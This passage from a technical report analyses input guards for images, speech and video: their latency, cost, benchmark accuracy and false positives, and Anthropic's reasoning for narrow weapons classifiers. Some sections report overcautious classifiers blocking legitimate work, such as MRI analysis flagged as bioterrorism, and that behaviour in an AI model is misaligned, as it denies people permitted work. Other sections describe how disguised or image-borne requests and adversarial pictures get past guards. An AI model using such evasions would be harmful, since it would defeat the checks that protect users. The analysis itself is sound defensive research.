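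Filter fees are too small to explain why a large general assistant would leave photos unscreened. The example service would pay $21,900 a year to check every photo at Amazon's or Microsoft's price, compared with over $3 million for Terra's answers. Even with a few reviewers and part of an engineer's time, screening would cost a few percent of what the service pays for Terra.

A small company with a few hundred photos a day has a more convincing case for skipping screening because of cost, though the cost is in the engineering rather than the fees. If the platform hosting its main model already offers an image filter, however, much of the work may be changing a setting and testing it, so the company should find out before citing cost as a reason. Cost is also a fair reason for operators to check some pages, frames or requests less closely if their users upload scanned archives or long videos,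 or if they give away answers from a very small model. Those operators would still have trouble justifying leaving every photo unchecked, because a free check exists for violence, sexual content and self-harm.

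## How long a check may take in chat, voice and video

Even a check that costs less than a tenth of a cent can make a product worse if users have to wait for it. In typed chat, the wait is usually too short to matter. Spoken conversation leaves much less time for a check, and speech is also harder to judge quickly.

### How long users already wait

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. It is the right measure for a check on an upload, because the check delays only the start of the answer.

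*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarises three rough thresholds from older research on computers. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, a delay of about a second leaves the user's train of thought intact, and attention drifts after about ten. The paper also reports an experiment in which 240 people did writing or advice tasks with an assistant whose first token always arrived after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The wait made no clear difference to how people used the assistant, but those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Participants often took a delay as a sign that the model was deliberating.

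Those participants had assigned tasks to finish, so they had little reason to give up. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied people who could leave, using 324,029 conversations from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Because of congestion at the model providers, the same model took different times to produce answers of the same length. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of roughly 22%. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of waits.

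Suppose a chat model starts answering after 600 milliseconds (ms) and takes 15 seconds to write the answer. A 250 ms check would lengthen the exchange by 1.6%. At the rate Chen and colleagues found, about three fewer conversations in every 10,000 would reach a second question. If only the wait before the first word mattered, the drop would be about 60 in every 10,000.

A model that starts replying after 600 ms is near the fast end of what users get. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports tests of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through a chat tool for researchers. With streaming, the first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds. The slowest 5% of replies took at least 0.67 seconds in the best configuration and at least 20.3 seconds in the worst. An extra 250 ms is hard to notice amid that variation, and almost any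 check can finish while a model reasons for ten seconds before answering.

The pause between speakers in human conversation is usually quoted as about 200 ms, though it varies with the language and the question. A voice model that starts speaking 300 ms after the user stops is already a little slower than that. A check that adds 250 ms would lengthen the pause to 550 ms, nearly three times the human one. Users may accept longer pauses from a machine, but voice products have more reason than chat products to worry about a delay of this size.

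### Before the model, alongside it, or after

If a guard takes g milliseconds and the model takes m to produce its first token, the wait depends on how the service arranges them:

- in series, the model starts only after the guard has finished, so the wait is g + m
- in parallel, both start together and the service holds the answer until the verdict, so the wait is the larger of g and m
- asynchronously, the service shows the answer as soon as it is ready, so the wait is m, but harmful content may appear first

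The table shows this calculation for the 600 ms chat model and the 300 ms voice model, each with a 250 ms guard and a 700 ms guard.

| Arrangement | Chat, 250 ms guard | Voice, 250 ms guard | Chat, 700 ms guard | Voice, 700 ms guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In series | 850 ms | 550 ms | 1,300 ms | 1,000 ms |
| In parallel | 600 ms | 300 ms | 700 ms | 700 ms |
| Asynchronous | 600 ms | 300 ms | 600 ms | 300 ms |

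Running the 250 ms guard in parallel removes the whole delay in both products. The guard's speed varies, though, so it needs some slack. If it took 500 ms on one voice turn in ten, those turns would start 200 ms late.

Checking an upload asynchronously is less risky than it looks in the asynchronous row, because the user can receive only what the model produces between its first token and the verdict. With a 700 ms guard in chat, that is 100 ms of text, or about ten characters at 25 tokens a second, the rate in Tan and colleagues' experiment. In voice, it is 400 ms of speech, or about one word. Much slower guards are riskier, since one that took five seconds would let through about 440 characters of chat.

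Several quick checks run one after another can add up to a long wait. A post on tianpan.co puts a typical stack at 200 to 400 ms but gives no source. The post sensibly recommends starting independent checks together, so that the user waits only for the slowest.

A service can also start checking an attachment before the user presses send. Someone who attaches a photo usually spends a few seconds typing a question about it, which is long enough to run a hash match and an image check on the photo. But a check for harm that comes from the photo and the question together, as with the medicine bottle, can't begin until the user has written the question.

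A cascade shortens the average wait but not the longest one. If a first stage takes 20 ms and sends 5.5% of photos to a guard that takes 250 ms, the average check takes about 34 ms. Users whose photos reach the guard wait 270 ms, and nearly all of them are harmless.

### What parallel running costs

When the service runs the guard and the model at the same time, the model does some work on requests that the guard then blocks. In the example service, an image check blocks 871 photos a day. Processing those photos and their prompts would cost about $3 a day at Terra's prices, or about $9 if the model also finished every answer.

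Blocking a document wastes more money. Taking in a 20-page document as images costs about 18 cents with Terra, so blocking 1% of the service's 10,000 daily documents would waste $18 a day. If an operator runs the guard and the model on the same machine, each may also slow the other down.

The larger risk is that the model acts before the check finishes. A model that only writes text can't do harm while the service holds back its answer. But an agent might send an email or delete a file after its first few tokens, and the service can't undo that by hiding the text. Even a web search can send private data to an outside site in its query.

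The service can let an agent start work but hold every tool call until the verdict on the input arrives. This rarely adds delay, since a guard that takes 250 ms normally finishes before a model that takes 600 ms to produce its first output. The rule still has to be explicit, because the guard might occasionally take two seconds. The operator also has to decide what happens if no verdict arrives. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure's content filter lets the request complete unfiltered in that case, which is a poor default for an agent with access to someone's email.

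Agents also gain the most from running the guard in parallel with the model. An agent that receives a screenshot at each of 30 steps would wait a total of 7.5 seconds for a 250 ms guard run in series, and would not wait at all if the guard ran alongside the model and always finished first.

### Measured guard speeds

On one Nvidia H100, a processor for data centres, Xu and colleagues' image guard SafeVision took an average of 65 ms to return a label alone and 313 ms to return a label with an explanation of under 30 words. These two modes match the two speeds given elsewhere in the paper, under 100 ms an image in a diagram and about 300 ms in the introduction.

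Avinash and colleagues timed Protect, their company's guard, from when an item was submitted until the label was complete. The table combines their medians with the averages from SafeVision's comparisons, so small differences between the two mean little.

| Guard | Input | Output | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision, 8 billion parameters | Image | Label | 65 ms | One H100 |
| SafeVision, 8 billion parameters | Image | Label and explanation | 313 ms | One H100 |
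| Azure image filter | Image | Severity scores | 211 ms | Microsoft's own |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Image | Label | 417 ms | One H100 |
| LLaVAGuard, 34 billion parameters | Image | Label and explanation | 2,184 ms | One H100 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a guard | Image | Label and explanation | 5,011 ms | OpenAI's own |
| Protect | Text | Label | 65 ms | Not stated with the result |
| Protect | Image | Label | 107 ms | Not stated with the result |
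| Protect | Audio | Label | 105 ms | Not stated with the result |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text | At most two tokens | 28 ms | One H100 |

By these figures, a purpose-built image guard that returns only a label fits easily inside a chat model's 600 ms, and probably inside a voice model's 300 ms. None of the timings includes a batch size, which is the number of requests a machine processes at once. Larger batches cost less per request, but each request may wait longer. Requests may also queue for a guard in production. At a peak of three times its average traffic, the example service would receive about three photos a second. One copy of a guard that took 107 ms a photo would be busy about 30% of the time, and a photo would wait about 20 ms if photos arrived at random.

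The speed of a check depends as much on software as on the model. SafeVision with explanations took 1,753 ms before Xu and colleagues optimised it, and faster serving software alone cut that to 555 ms. When they added four written examples to the instructions to teach it new categories, the time rose from 313 to 766 ms.

Protect is slower than the figure in its row if a service checks for all of its categories. Running Protect's four adapters one after another on a recording would take about 420 ms.

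#### One token or a page of reasons

Guards write their output one token at a time, so longer outputs take more time. Protect took a median of 26 ms on text when limited to two tokens, and the older text guard WildGuard took 22 ms. For every input type, Protect took about 700 ms to write both a label and an explanation.

SafeVision, like Protect, outputs the label before the explanation, so an operator can act on the label without waiting for the rest. A guard that reasons first, such as GuardReasoner-Omni, makes the user wait until the reasoning is finished. If SafeVision's explanations run to about 40 tokens, each token takes about 6 ms, and 500 tokens of reasoning at that speed would take about three seconds. That is too slow for a blocking check on ordinary chat, but an operator could use it on the few items that a faster check flags, or run it alongside a model that itself reasons for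 several seconds.

### Checks on the answer take longer

A check on a photo can run once, but a check on the answer can't start until the model has written something. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for its guardrails software, describes a default mode in which every check finishes before the user receives any output. In that mode, the user would wait more than 15 seconds for the 15-second answer. In the faster mode, the answer starts streaming as soon as the checks on the input finish.

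Services that scan the answer in chunks fall between the two. A 200-character chunk takes two seconds to write at 25 tokens a second and half a second at 100, and the user sees none of it until the scan finishes. An operator who accepts that delay to screen text would find it hard to justify rejecting an image check for adding 250 ms, especially if running the check in parallel would hide the delay.

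Holding back an answer until it is complete may also make users rate it lower. Chen and colleagues found that compar:IA sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of streaming a new one. The same text won 57% of decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared in one block, and voters more often called the block version superficial or incorrect. Those voters hadn't waited for a safety check, so the result may not carry over exactly. Still, a service that has checked a whole answer could easily release it gradually.

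#### Microsoft's asynchronous filter

By default, Azure holds each chunk of an answer until the filter has passed it. Developers dislike how this looks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, describes text arriving slowly and in big chunks, and lists switching to Azure's asynchronous filter as a fix users have reported.

When Microsoft (2023) announced that filter, only approved customers with uses such as summarisation or code generation could turn it on. Any customer can now do so, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Tokens go to the user as the model writes them, with no added delay, and the filter checks them afterwards. If it finds a violation, the stream stops. Microsoft guarantees only that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

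A thousand characters is two-thirds of the 1,500-character answer in the example service, and a shorter answer could appear in full before the signal. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for song lyrics, and the flagged passage is nearly 1,000 characters long by the time the stream stops. Microsoft tells developers to remove such text from the screen afterwards, but the user may already have copied it. Microsoft recommends the mode for internal tools and writing assistants, and the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

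Microsoft lists the supported input for both modes as "Text; all GPT models". In the sample output, the prompt's results appear before the answer begins, as in the default mode. The asynchronous filter therefore seems to change only when Azure checks the answer, so it probably won't speed up a check on a photo. It doesn't help with speech either. Microsoft's *Audio capabilities in Azure OpenAI in Azure AI Foundry Models* describes GPT-4o's real-time voice model as built for low-latency conversation, but the streaming modes that Microsoft documents are for text.

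### Why live speech is hardest

A photo arrives all at once, but a spoken request takes several seconds and may not become harmful until its last word. At 150 words a minute, two seconds of speech contain about five words, such as "How much of this would", which could begin a question about a recipe or a poisoning.

Protect's median of 105 ms for audio doesn't reflect this problem, because the guard received complete recordings. Its times still varied far more for audio than for images, most likely because recordings differ in length. The slowest 5% of recordings took at least 321 ms, about three times the median, while the slowest 5% of images took at least 120 ms.

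Suppose a service checks speech in separate windows of w seconds. A harmful phrase can end at any point in a window, so on average it waits w/2 seconds for the window to close, and then for the guard. With two-second windows and a 105 ms guard, the average delay is about 1.1 seconds and the longest about 2.1. Shorter windows reduce the delay but give the guard fewer words to judge. The service can keep the context by checking everything said so far, once a second. For a turn of n seconds, the guard then processes

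1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1) / 2

seconds of audio. A 20-second turn needs 210 seconds of processing, more than ten times as much as a single check at the end.

A single check at the end can judge the whole turn, but it starts when the user is already expecting a reply. Running Protect and then the 300 ms voice model would bring the typical wait to about 405 ms and the wait for the slowest 5% to at least 621 ms. Running both at once would usually add no delay, but in the slowest 5% of cases the reply would start at least 21 ms late.

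Voice services can hide some of this delay by running the check during the short silence they usually wait for before deciding that the user has finished. If a service waits 300 ms, a guard that starts when the silence begins will normally finish before the model starts. If the user was only pausing, the service discards the verdict and checks again later. It pays for some extra runs, but the user doesn't wait any longer.

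Converting speech to text before checking it, as LiteLLM's voice check does, adds a step. If the transcript were ready 200 ms after the user stopped talking and a text guard then took 65 ms, a model that waited for the check would start its reply after 565 ms. If the model and the check ran in parallel, the reply would still start at 300 ms, but the check would finish only 35 ms before it. A service that transcribes while the user is talking has only the last few words left to process when the user stops.

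The model's spoken answer is harder still to check, because the service can delete text from a screen but can't take back a sentence the user has heard. Suppose the model generates speech twice as fast as the user hears it. The first two seconds of speech take one second to generate, so checking them before playback would more than triple the 300 ms wait. After that, generation runs ahead of playback, so the service can check later speech before the user hears it. A workable compromise is to play the opening unscreened and hold back the rest until it passes the check.

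### Video, live and uploaded

Uploaded video is slow to check mainly because it has many frames. At one frame a second, a one-minute clip has 60 frames, and a guard that takes 107 ms per frame would need about 6.4 seconds to check them one after another. Eight copies of the guard running in parallel would need under a second. One copy would take about 2.1 seconds to check a 20-page document as images. The service can start either check during the upload, so users who type a question before sending may not notice the delay.

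In a live video call, a user might point a phone at a machine and ask how to repair it. A guard that takes 107 ms per frame can check one frame a second as the video arrives, and a single copy could handle about nine calls at once. By the time the user finishes the question, the guard has checked every frame except perhaps the last. If that final check runs in parallel with the model, the user would normally not notice the delay.

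As with speech, a guard must wait for enough input before it can recognise harm that lies in movement. At one frame a second, a guard that needs eight frames to recognise an action needs eight seconds of video, and the model may have answered by then. Sampling four frames a second would cut this to two seconds, but the guard would have four times as many frames to process.

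## What screening non-text inputs catches, misses and wrongly blocks

Even a cheap, fast check on images does little good if the model would have refused the harmful requests anyway. Its value depends on how many harmful answers it prevents that the model's refusals and the check on its answers would miss, and on how many harmless users it turns away. Researchers have measured parts of this for images, but much less for speech.

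### Harmful requests sent as pictures

The test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a direct measurement. They sent the same 100 harmful requests, as typed text and as pictures, to three open models, with and without an input guard. The table shows how many of the 100 requests drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Typed, no guard | Picture, no guard | Picture, two text-only guards | Picture, guard that reads images |
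|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3 | 6 | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 8 | 7 and 9 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 45 | 60 | 59 and 61 | 2 |

With 100 requests per cell, the 15-point rise for Pixtral, a 2024 model, is unlikely to be chance, but the 3-point rises for the other two models, both from 2025, easily could be. For those two newer models, harmful requests failed about as often when sent as pictures as when typed.

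Counting a guard's blocks exaggerates what it adds. The image-reading guard blocked 99 of the 100 pictures sent to InternVL3, but the model alone would have given only 8 harmful answers, so it would have refused 91 of the blocked pictures anyway. With Pixtral, 98 blocks prevented 58 harmful answers. Total refusals don't measure what a guard adds either. InternVL3 and the image-reading guard together refused all 100 pictures, while InternVL3 with a text-only guard refused 91, even though that guard blocked none of them.

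These requests were plainly worded. InternVL3 gave harmful answers to 5% of them in typed form, but to 39% and 57% when Zhang and colleagues disguised the wording in two different ways. The text guard WildGuard blocked every plain request but only 28% to 30% of the disguised ones. It lowered the share of harmful answers from InternVL3 and Pixtral by 9 to 20 percentage points. A model's good record on plain requests is therefore weak evidence that it needs no guard, and text screening can also miss most disguised requests. The image-reading guard was tested only on plain requests, so its near-perfect results probably overstate how well it works.

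Zhang and colleagues also tested five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attaching an unrelated picture to a disguised typed request changed the success rate by −9 to +4 points, so the presence of an image alone doesn't seem to weaken a model's refusals much.

The percentages depend on who decides what counts as harmful. Zhang and colleagues had four AI judges score the same answers to disguised requests. The judges agreed on which setups were safer, but the success rates calculated from their scores differed by a factor of two to four. Comparing success rates across papers is therefore risky.

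None of these tests used speech. Zhu, Liu and colleagues mention several benchmarks of spoken attacks on audio models, but say that safety models for audio are underexplored. Studies that send the same requests typed and spoken, with a guard switched on and off, are hard to find, so operators of voice products have to guess how much an audio check would add.

### What an F1 score measures

Studies of guards on their own are much more common, and they usually report F1. It combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

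F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set has 100 harmful items, and a guard flags 80 of them along with 20 harmless ones. Precision and recall are both 80%, so F1 is 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. Harmless items that the guard correctly passes don't affect F1. They do count towards accuracy, the share of all items that the guard labels correctly, so a useless guard can still have fairly high accuracy. In a test by Zhu, Wen and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled every picture in three image collections as safe. Its average accuracy was 64%, and its F1 was 0.

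A guard that calls every picture safe has an accuracy equal to the share of safe pictures, so that result implies that 44% of the pictures in VLGuard were harmful, 38% in UnsafeBench and 25% in LlavaGuard. Ordinary photo services receive a far smaller share of harmful pictures.

### Scores on images

The best-known comparison of image guards also uses those three collections. *Shieldstral* reports that in Mistral's own tests, the guard of that name had an average F1 of 83.8 and OmniGuard-7B had 77.6. LlavaGuard-7B scored 71.6, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. LlavaGuard-7B did best of all on the collection its own developers built, with 81.4. Mistral used only part of that collection because some images were no longer available.

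Mistral had an incentive to make rival models look bad in its tests, but its scores for two of them can be partly checked. Zhu, Wen and colleagues had run the same three collections and got about 75 for their own OmniGuard-7B and 70.9 for a 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard, both within three points of Mistral's figures. Shieldstral's own score still comes from Mistral's test.

Shieldstral averaged 84.9 on text, about a point higher than its image score. The text and image collections differ in difficulty, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a good image guard can now be about as reliable as a good text guard. However, two of the three image collections contain only pictures, so they test whether a guard recognises a violent or sexual photo, not whether it can judge a harmless-looking photo that comes with a harmful question.

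### Scores across four input types

Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested their guard, GuardReasoner-Omni, on 24 collections of requests. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter version, with averages weighted by collection size.

| Input | GuardReasoner-Omni | Another guard or model in the same tests | Collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.0 | Qwen3Guard 4B, 84.3 | Nine, including ToxicChat, HarmBench and WildGuardTest |
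| Images, some with text | 92.4 | GuardReasoner-VL 7B, 76.1 | VLGuard, LlavaGuard, UnsafeBench, SPA-VL, HoliSafe |
| Video, some with text | 81.2 | GuardReasoner-VL 3B, 71.3 | XD-Violence, UCF-Crime, FVC, SafeSora, VA-SafetyBench |
| Audio, some with text | 86.0 | Qwen3-Omni 30B, 83.6 | MuTox, Jailbreak-AudioBench, AdvBench, Nemotron, VA-SafetyBench |

The image score probably overstates how well the guard would do on new content. Four of the five image collections also supplied training data, so the guard was trained on pictures and labels much like those in the test. The same is true of three of the video collections and two of the audio ones. Among video collections that aren't in the training list, the guard scored 69.1 on FVC but 91.4 on the video part of VA-SafetyBench.

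Llama Guard 4 scored 38.8 on the image collections. It doesn't accept video, so the researchers gave it 16 still frames from each clip and counted the clip as flagged if the model flagged any frame. It averaged 52.7 on video this way, but only 8.2 on UCF-Crime, a collection of crime footage. Many of these clips have no conversation for the model to assess.

#### Why the audio average misleads

GuardReasoner-Omni scored between 98 and 100 on three of the five audio collections and 45.4 on MuTox, which contains recorded speech in many languages. Zhu, Wen and colleagues found the same pattern with OmniGuard-7B, which scored 87.8 on written requests that a speech synthesiser read aloud and 43.7 on the English part of MuTox.

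OmniGuard's accuracy on MuTox was much higher, at 75.4%. Together, the two figures imply that for every 1,000 recordings, the guard correctly flagged about 95 harmful ones and made 246 mistakes, either missing harm or flagging harmless speech, which is two to three errors for every correct flag.

Word recognition alone can explain the high scores, because a synthesised request such as "explain how to make a bomb" contains the same words as the typed version. The original AdvBench, one of the collections on which GuardReasoner-Omni scored 100, contains only harmful requests. If the spoken version does too, a guard that flagged every recording would also score 100. Toxic speech among real people depends more on tone, slang and context. The current evidence supports using audio guards to catch spoken versions of dangerous requests, but gives little reason to trust them to detect harassment in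 a voice chat.

#### Input types missing from the training data

Guards can catch some harm in input types they were never trained to judge. Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained versions of OmniGuard with one of the four input types left out. The average F1 was 79.4 on the missing type and 81.8 on the types each version was trained on. A shortage of labelled recordings or video clips is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears. But the underlying model could already process all four types, so this doesn't mean that a text-only guard can screen images.

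### When only the combination is harmful

Guards' scores drop much further when a picture and its text are harmful only in combination. Cui and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for these prompts and for prompts whose harm is obvious, which is enough to calculate how many harmful prompts each guard caught.

| Guard | Obvious harm, 365 prompts | Harm only in combination, 210 prompts |
|---|---|---|
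| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 171 caught (47%) | 9 caught (4%) |
| ShieldVLM | 331 caught (91%) | 176 caught (84%) |

Both guards raised few false alarms. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged no harmless prompts in either test. ShieldVLM, which Cui and colleagues built, flagged 2 of 359 in the first test and 3 of 210 in the second. ShieldVLM had an advantage on combined harm because those test prompts came from the same collection as its training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without special training, caught about 85% of the combined cases and flagged about 7% of the harmless prompts.

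The two sets of prompts also come from different sources, so some of Llama Guard 3 Vision's drop may reflect a change of subject matter. Scores can depend more on the test than on the guard. OpenAI's moderation endpoint had an F1 of 86 on posts and memes with obvious harm, such as hateful ones, but 15 on harmful prompts written for AI models. A social network moderator and a chat assistant operator could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about it.

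#### Does the answer check cover the gap?

On images, GuardReasoner-Omni had an F1 of 92.4 on requests but 70.6 on the model's answers, and the older GuardReasoner-VL 7B scored 76.1 and 63.4. The comparison is imperfect because the request scores cover five collections and the answer scores cover only SPA-VL. Meta found answers easier to judge than requests with Llama Guard 3 Vision, as supporters of text-only screening expect. On audio, GuardReasoner-Omni's score did not drop, with 86.0 on requests and 87.8 on answers. Given the image results and Cui and colleagues' finding that exchanges were harder to judge than prompts, it is unsafe to assume that an answer check will catch what an input check would have caught.

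### How rare harm turns good scores into bad ones

If one photo in 10,000 were harmful, a tenth of the rate in the earlier examples, a service receiving 80,000 photos a day would get eight harmful ones. A check with a recall of 0.8 would catch six or seven of them. It would also block about 800 harmless photos a day at a false-positive rate of 1%, or about 40 at 0.05%.

The same guard would look excellent in a benchmark. The table compares its results on a test set of 2,000 photos, half of them harmful, with its results on one day of traffic, assuming a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 1%.

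| | Test set | One day of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful photos caught | 800 | 6.4 |
| Harmful photos missed | 200 | 1.6 |
| Harmless photos blocked | 10 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 99% | 0.8% |
| F1 | 88 | 1.6 |

Over a day of traffic, the guard wrongly blocks more than 100 inputs for each one it blocks correctly. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would make about one block in seven correct.

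An F1 score says very little about the false-positive rate. Imagine that a guard scored 83.8, Shieldstral's average, on a single test set in which 40% of the pictures were harmful. Each of these combinations would produce that score:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Harmless photos blocked a day |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | 7% | About 5,800 |
| 90% | 17% | About 13,200 |
| 100% | 26% | About 20,600 |

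An operator who chose a guard by its F1 score could end up with any of those in this table. Raising Shieldstral's threshold above the default of 0.5 would reduce wrong blocks, but the published averages don't show how much recall would fall.

#### False-positive rates in tests

Zhang and colleagues measured wrong blocks separately, sending harmless requests both as pictures and as typed text. When the requests were pictures, the image-reading guard blocked 11 of 100 ordinary ones and 81 of 100 that merely sounded dangerous. When they were typed, it blocked 14 and 76, so reading images did not make it stricter overall. The text guard Llama Guard 3 8B blocked only 1 ordinary typed request and 10 that sounded dangerous, but it missed 19 of the 100 plain harmful requests that WildGuard caught.

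At a false-positive rate of 11%, the example service would wrongly block about 8,800 photos a day. The real figure should be much lower, because the test pictures all contained written requests, while most users upload photos of pets, receipts and homework. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their rates as forecasts, because their two sets of harmless requests gave such different results.

Specialists are the most likely to be wrongly blocked. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 automatically sent 8% to 9% of the firm's benchmark tasks to a weaker model. A medical physicist called the system unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear", and other users said it had flagged the analysis of MRI scans as bioterrorism. Benchmark tasks are harder and more technical than ordinary questions, so most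 users would see a lower rate, though a hospital that uploads scans all day might see a higher one.

Attackers can also cause wrong blocks deliberately. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker with full access to a guard could make invisible changes to harmless pictures. Four image-reading guards flagged the altered pictures 78% to 84% of the time.

### When a check is worth running

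An operator can put these quantities into one rule. Screening an item is worthwhile when

b × r × H > c + (1 − b) × f × W

The symbols stand for:

- b, the base rate, or the chance that the item is harmful
- r, the chance that the check stops a harmful item that every other layer would have let through
- H, the harm done by one such miss
- c, the cost of running the check once
- f, the false-positive rate
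- W, the cost of one wrong block, including the user's lost time and the chance that the user leaves

The left side is the average harm the check prevents per item. The right side is the operator's loss, which is c on every item plus W on each harmless item the check flags. Each quantity except c is an average over many different cases.

Most mistakes in using the rule come from r, which is lower than the guard's benchmark recall because the model would refuse some of the harmful requests that the guard catches. The image-reading guard blocked nearly every picture in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but r was 0.06 with Qwen3-VL, 0.08 with InternVL3 and 0.58 with Pixtral. An answer check would lower r further. If it caught 80% of Pixtral's harmful answers, and was equally likely to catch those the input guard would have prevented, r would fall from 0.58 to about 0.12.

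Dividing both sides by b × r gives the break-even value of H, the smallest average harm per miss that justifies the check. The table assumes that one photo in 10,000 is harmful, that the check costs $0.00075, which is Amazon's price, and that a wrong block costs $1. Answering complaints would account for about 17 cents of that dollar under the earlier assumptions.

| Main model and other layers | r | Break-even H, f = 0.05% | Break-even H, f = 1% | Break-even H, f = 11% |
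|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral, no answer check | 0.58 | $22 | $185 | $1,910 |
| Pixtral, with an answer check | 0.12 | $108 | $927 | $9,550 |
| InternVL3, no answer check | 0.08 | $156 | $1,340 | $13,800 |
| Qwen3-VL, no answer check | 0.06 | $208 | $1,790 | $18,500 |

The first column of dollar figures is optimistic. Raising the guard's threshold until it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of photos would also make it catch fewer harmful ones, which lowers r. The values of 0.06 and 0.08 are also based on six and eight harmful answers, so either could be off by half.

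The filter's fee hardly matters when wrong blocks are common. At a false-positive rate of 1%, wrong blocks cost about 13 times as much as the fee, so a free filter would lower the break-even harm by only 7%. An operator with money to spend would do better to build a cascade, in which a second check reviews whatever the first one flags. If the first check wrongly flags 5% of harmless photos and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the combined rate is 0.05%, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. The operator could also answer flagged requests with a more cautious model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This leaves the false-positive rate unchanged but makes each mistake less disruptive for the user.

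A few photos can account for most of the average harm. If 99 of every 100 missed photos do $1 of harm each and one does $1 million, the average is about $10,000. That average would justify the check in most cells of the table, almost entirely because of one photo. The operator would do better to apply the rule to each category separately.

The right value of b is the one that would hold without the check, since people may stop sending harmful photos once it is running.

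The values of r above cover only harmful answers. The operator has to estimate r separately for illegal uploads and for actions that an agent takes before it answers. In those cases, r may be close to the check's full recall.

#### The numbers that are missing

Only c is easy to look up. Public figures for the other five range from partial to almost nonexistent.

| Quantity | What is public | How an operator could find it |
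|---|---|---|
| c | List prices | Read the price page |
| f | Benchmark results, and Anthropic's refusal rate for a text system | Run the check for a day without blocking |
| r | Benchmark recall, and a few tests with the guard on and off | Send known harmful requests with and without the check |
| b | Hard to find for uploads to AI services | Label a random sample of uploads |
| W | Hard to find | Compare how often blocked and unblocked users return |
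| H | No agreed value | Make a judgement for each category |

The false-positive rate is the easiest missing figure to estimate. When harm is this rare, almost everything a check flags is harmless, so the share of photos it flags is close to its false-positive rate. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, the check would flag 1.008% of photos. Providers that run these filters across many customers could publish this share without revealing anything about individual users.

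Measuring b, the share of photos that are harmful, takes more work. If reviewers labelled 10,000 random photos and found no harmful ones, the operator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 were harmful. At 30 seconds a photo and $20 an hour, the labelling would cost about $1,670. Because the photos are private, the operator would first need users' permission or a way to remove identifying details. A provider may also be reluctant to publish b, since a high figure would be embarrassing and people might respond to a low one by asking why it blocks so many harmless users.

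An operator can judge H against the break-even figure. With Pixtral, no answer check and a 1% false-positive rate, screening breaks even when an average missed photo does $185 of harm. Most people would put a crude joke below that figure and working instructions for a bomb above it.

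## How providers and safety frameworks justify the coverage they choose

An operator who applies the break-even rule has to put a value on the harm done by one missed item. Model developers make a similar judgement when they decide which harms, users and inputs their classifiers should cover. Anthropic explained its judgement at length in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Its argument for narrow coverage is strong for weapons, but it doesn't extend to most of the harm from photos and recordings.

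### Anthropic's argument for a narrow target

Anthropic assigns its models to AI Safety Levels, with stronger protections for more dangerous models. Level 3 requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that this standard could be interpreted in several ways. It took the standard to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected stricter interpretations that would require the safeguards to block every path to harm or to work every time.

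Anthropic defended this interpretation by arguing that very restrictive measures would contradict its scaling policy if their costs were out of proportion to their benefits. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, called for risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Anthropic also saw no way to quantify the risk from real-world statistics, so the standard has no numerical target, such as a minimum recall.

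Anthropic assumed the attackers would have a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree. After consulting biosecurity specialists, it concluded that making a weapon would take them weeks or months and that they would need help with dozens of questions. A single answer that the classifiers miss would therefore help them little. The main danger is a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly any question in the field without making the model's answers much worse.

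Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers that block a narrow class of information, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't aim to block single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin, although the classifiers often block these too. It expects a narrow target to leave most users unaffected, which also gives them less reason to look for jailbreaks. Biologists are an exception. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 to block many fewer harmless requests.

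Customers whose legitimate work needs the blocked material can apply for an exemption, and Anthropic vets them by hand. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), by February 2026 one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had one. Anthropic doesn't require the classifiers for Claude Gov, a version for US government networks that handle secret information, and relies on the government's security clearances instead.

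#### Short requests and late checks

The argument is weakest if someone can get a detailed plan in one short session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic accepts that this might happen and has no confident view of how likely it is. It left such cases out of its main analysis, though it believes the classifiers reduce the risk from them too.

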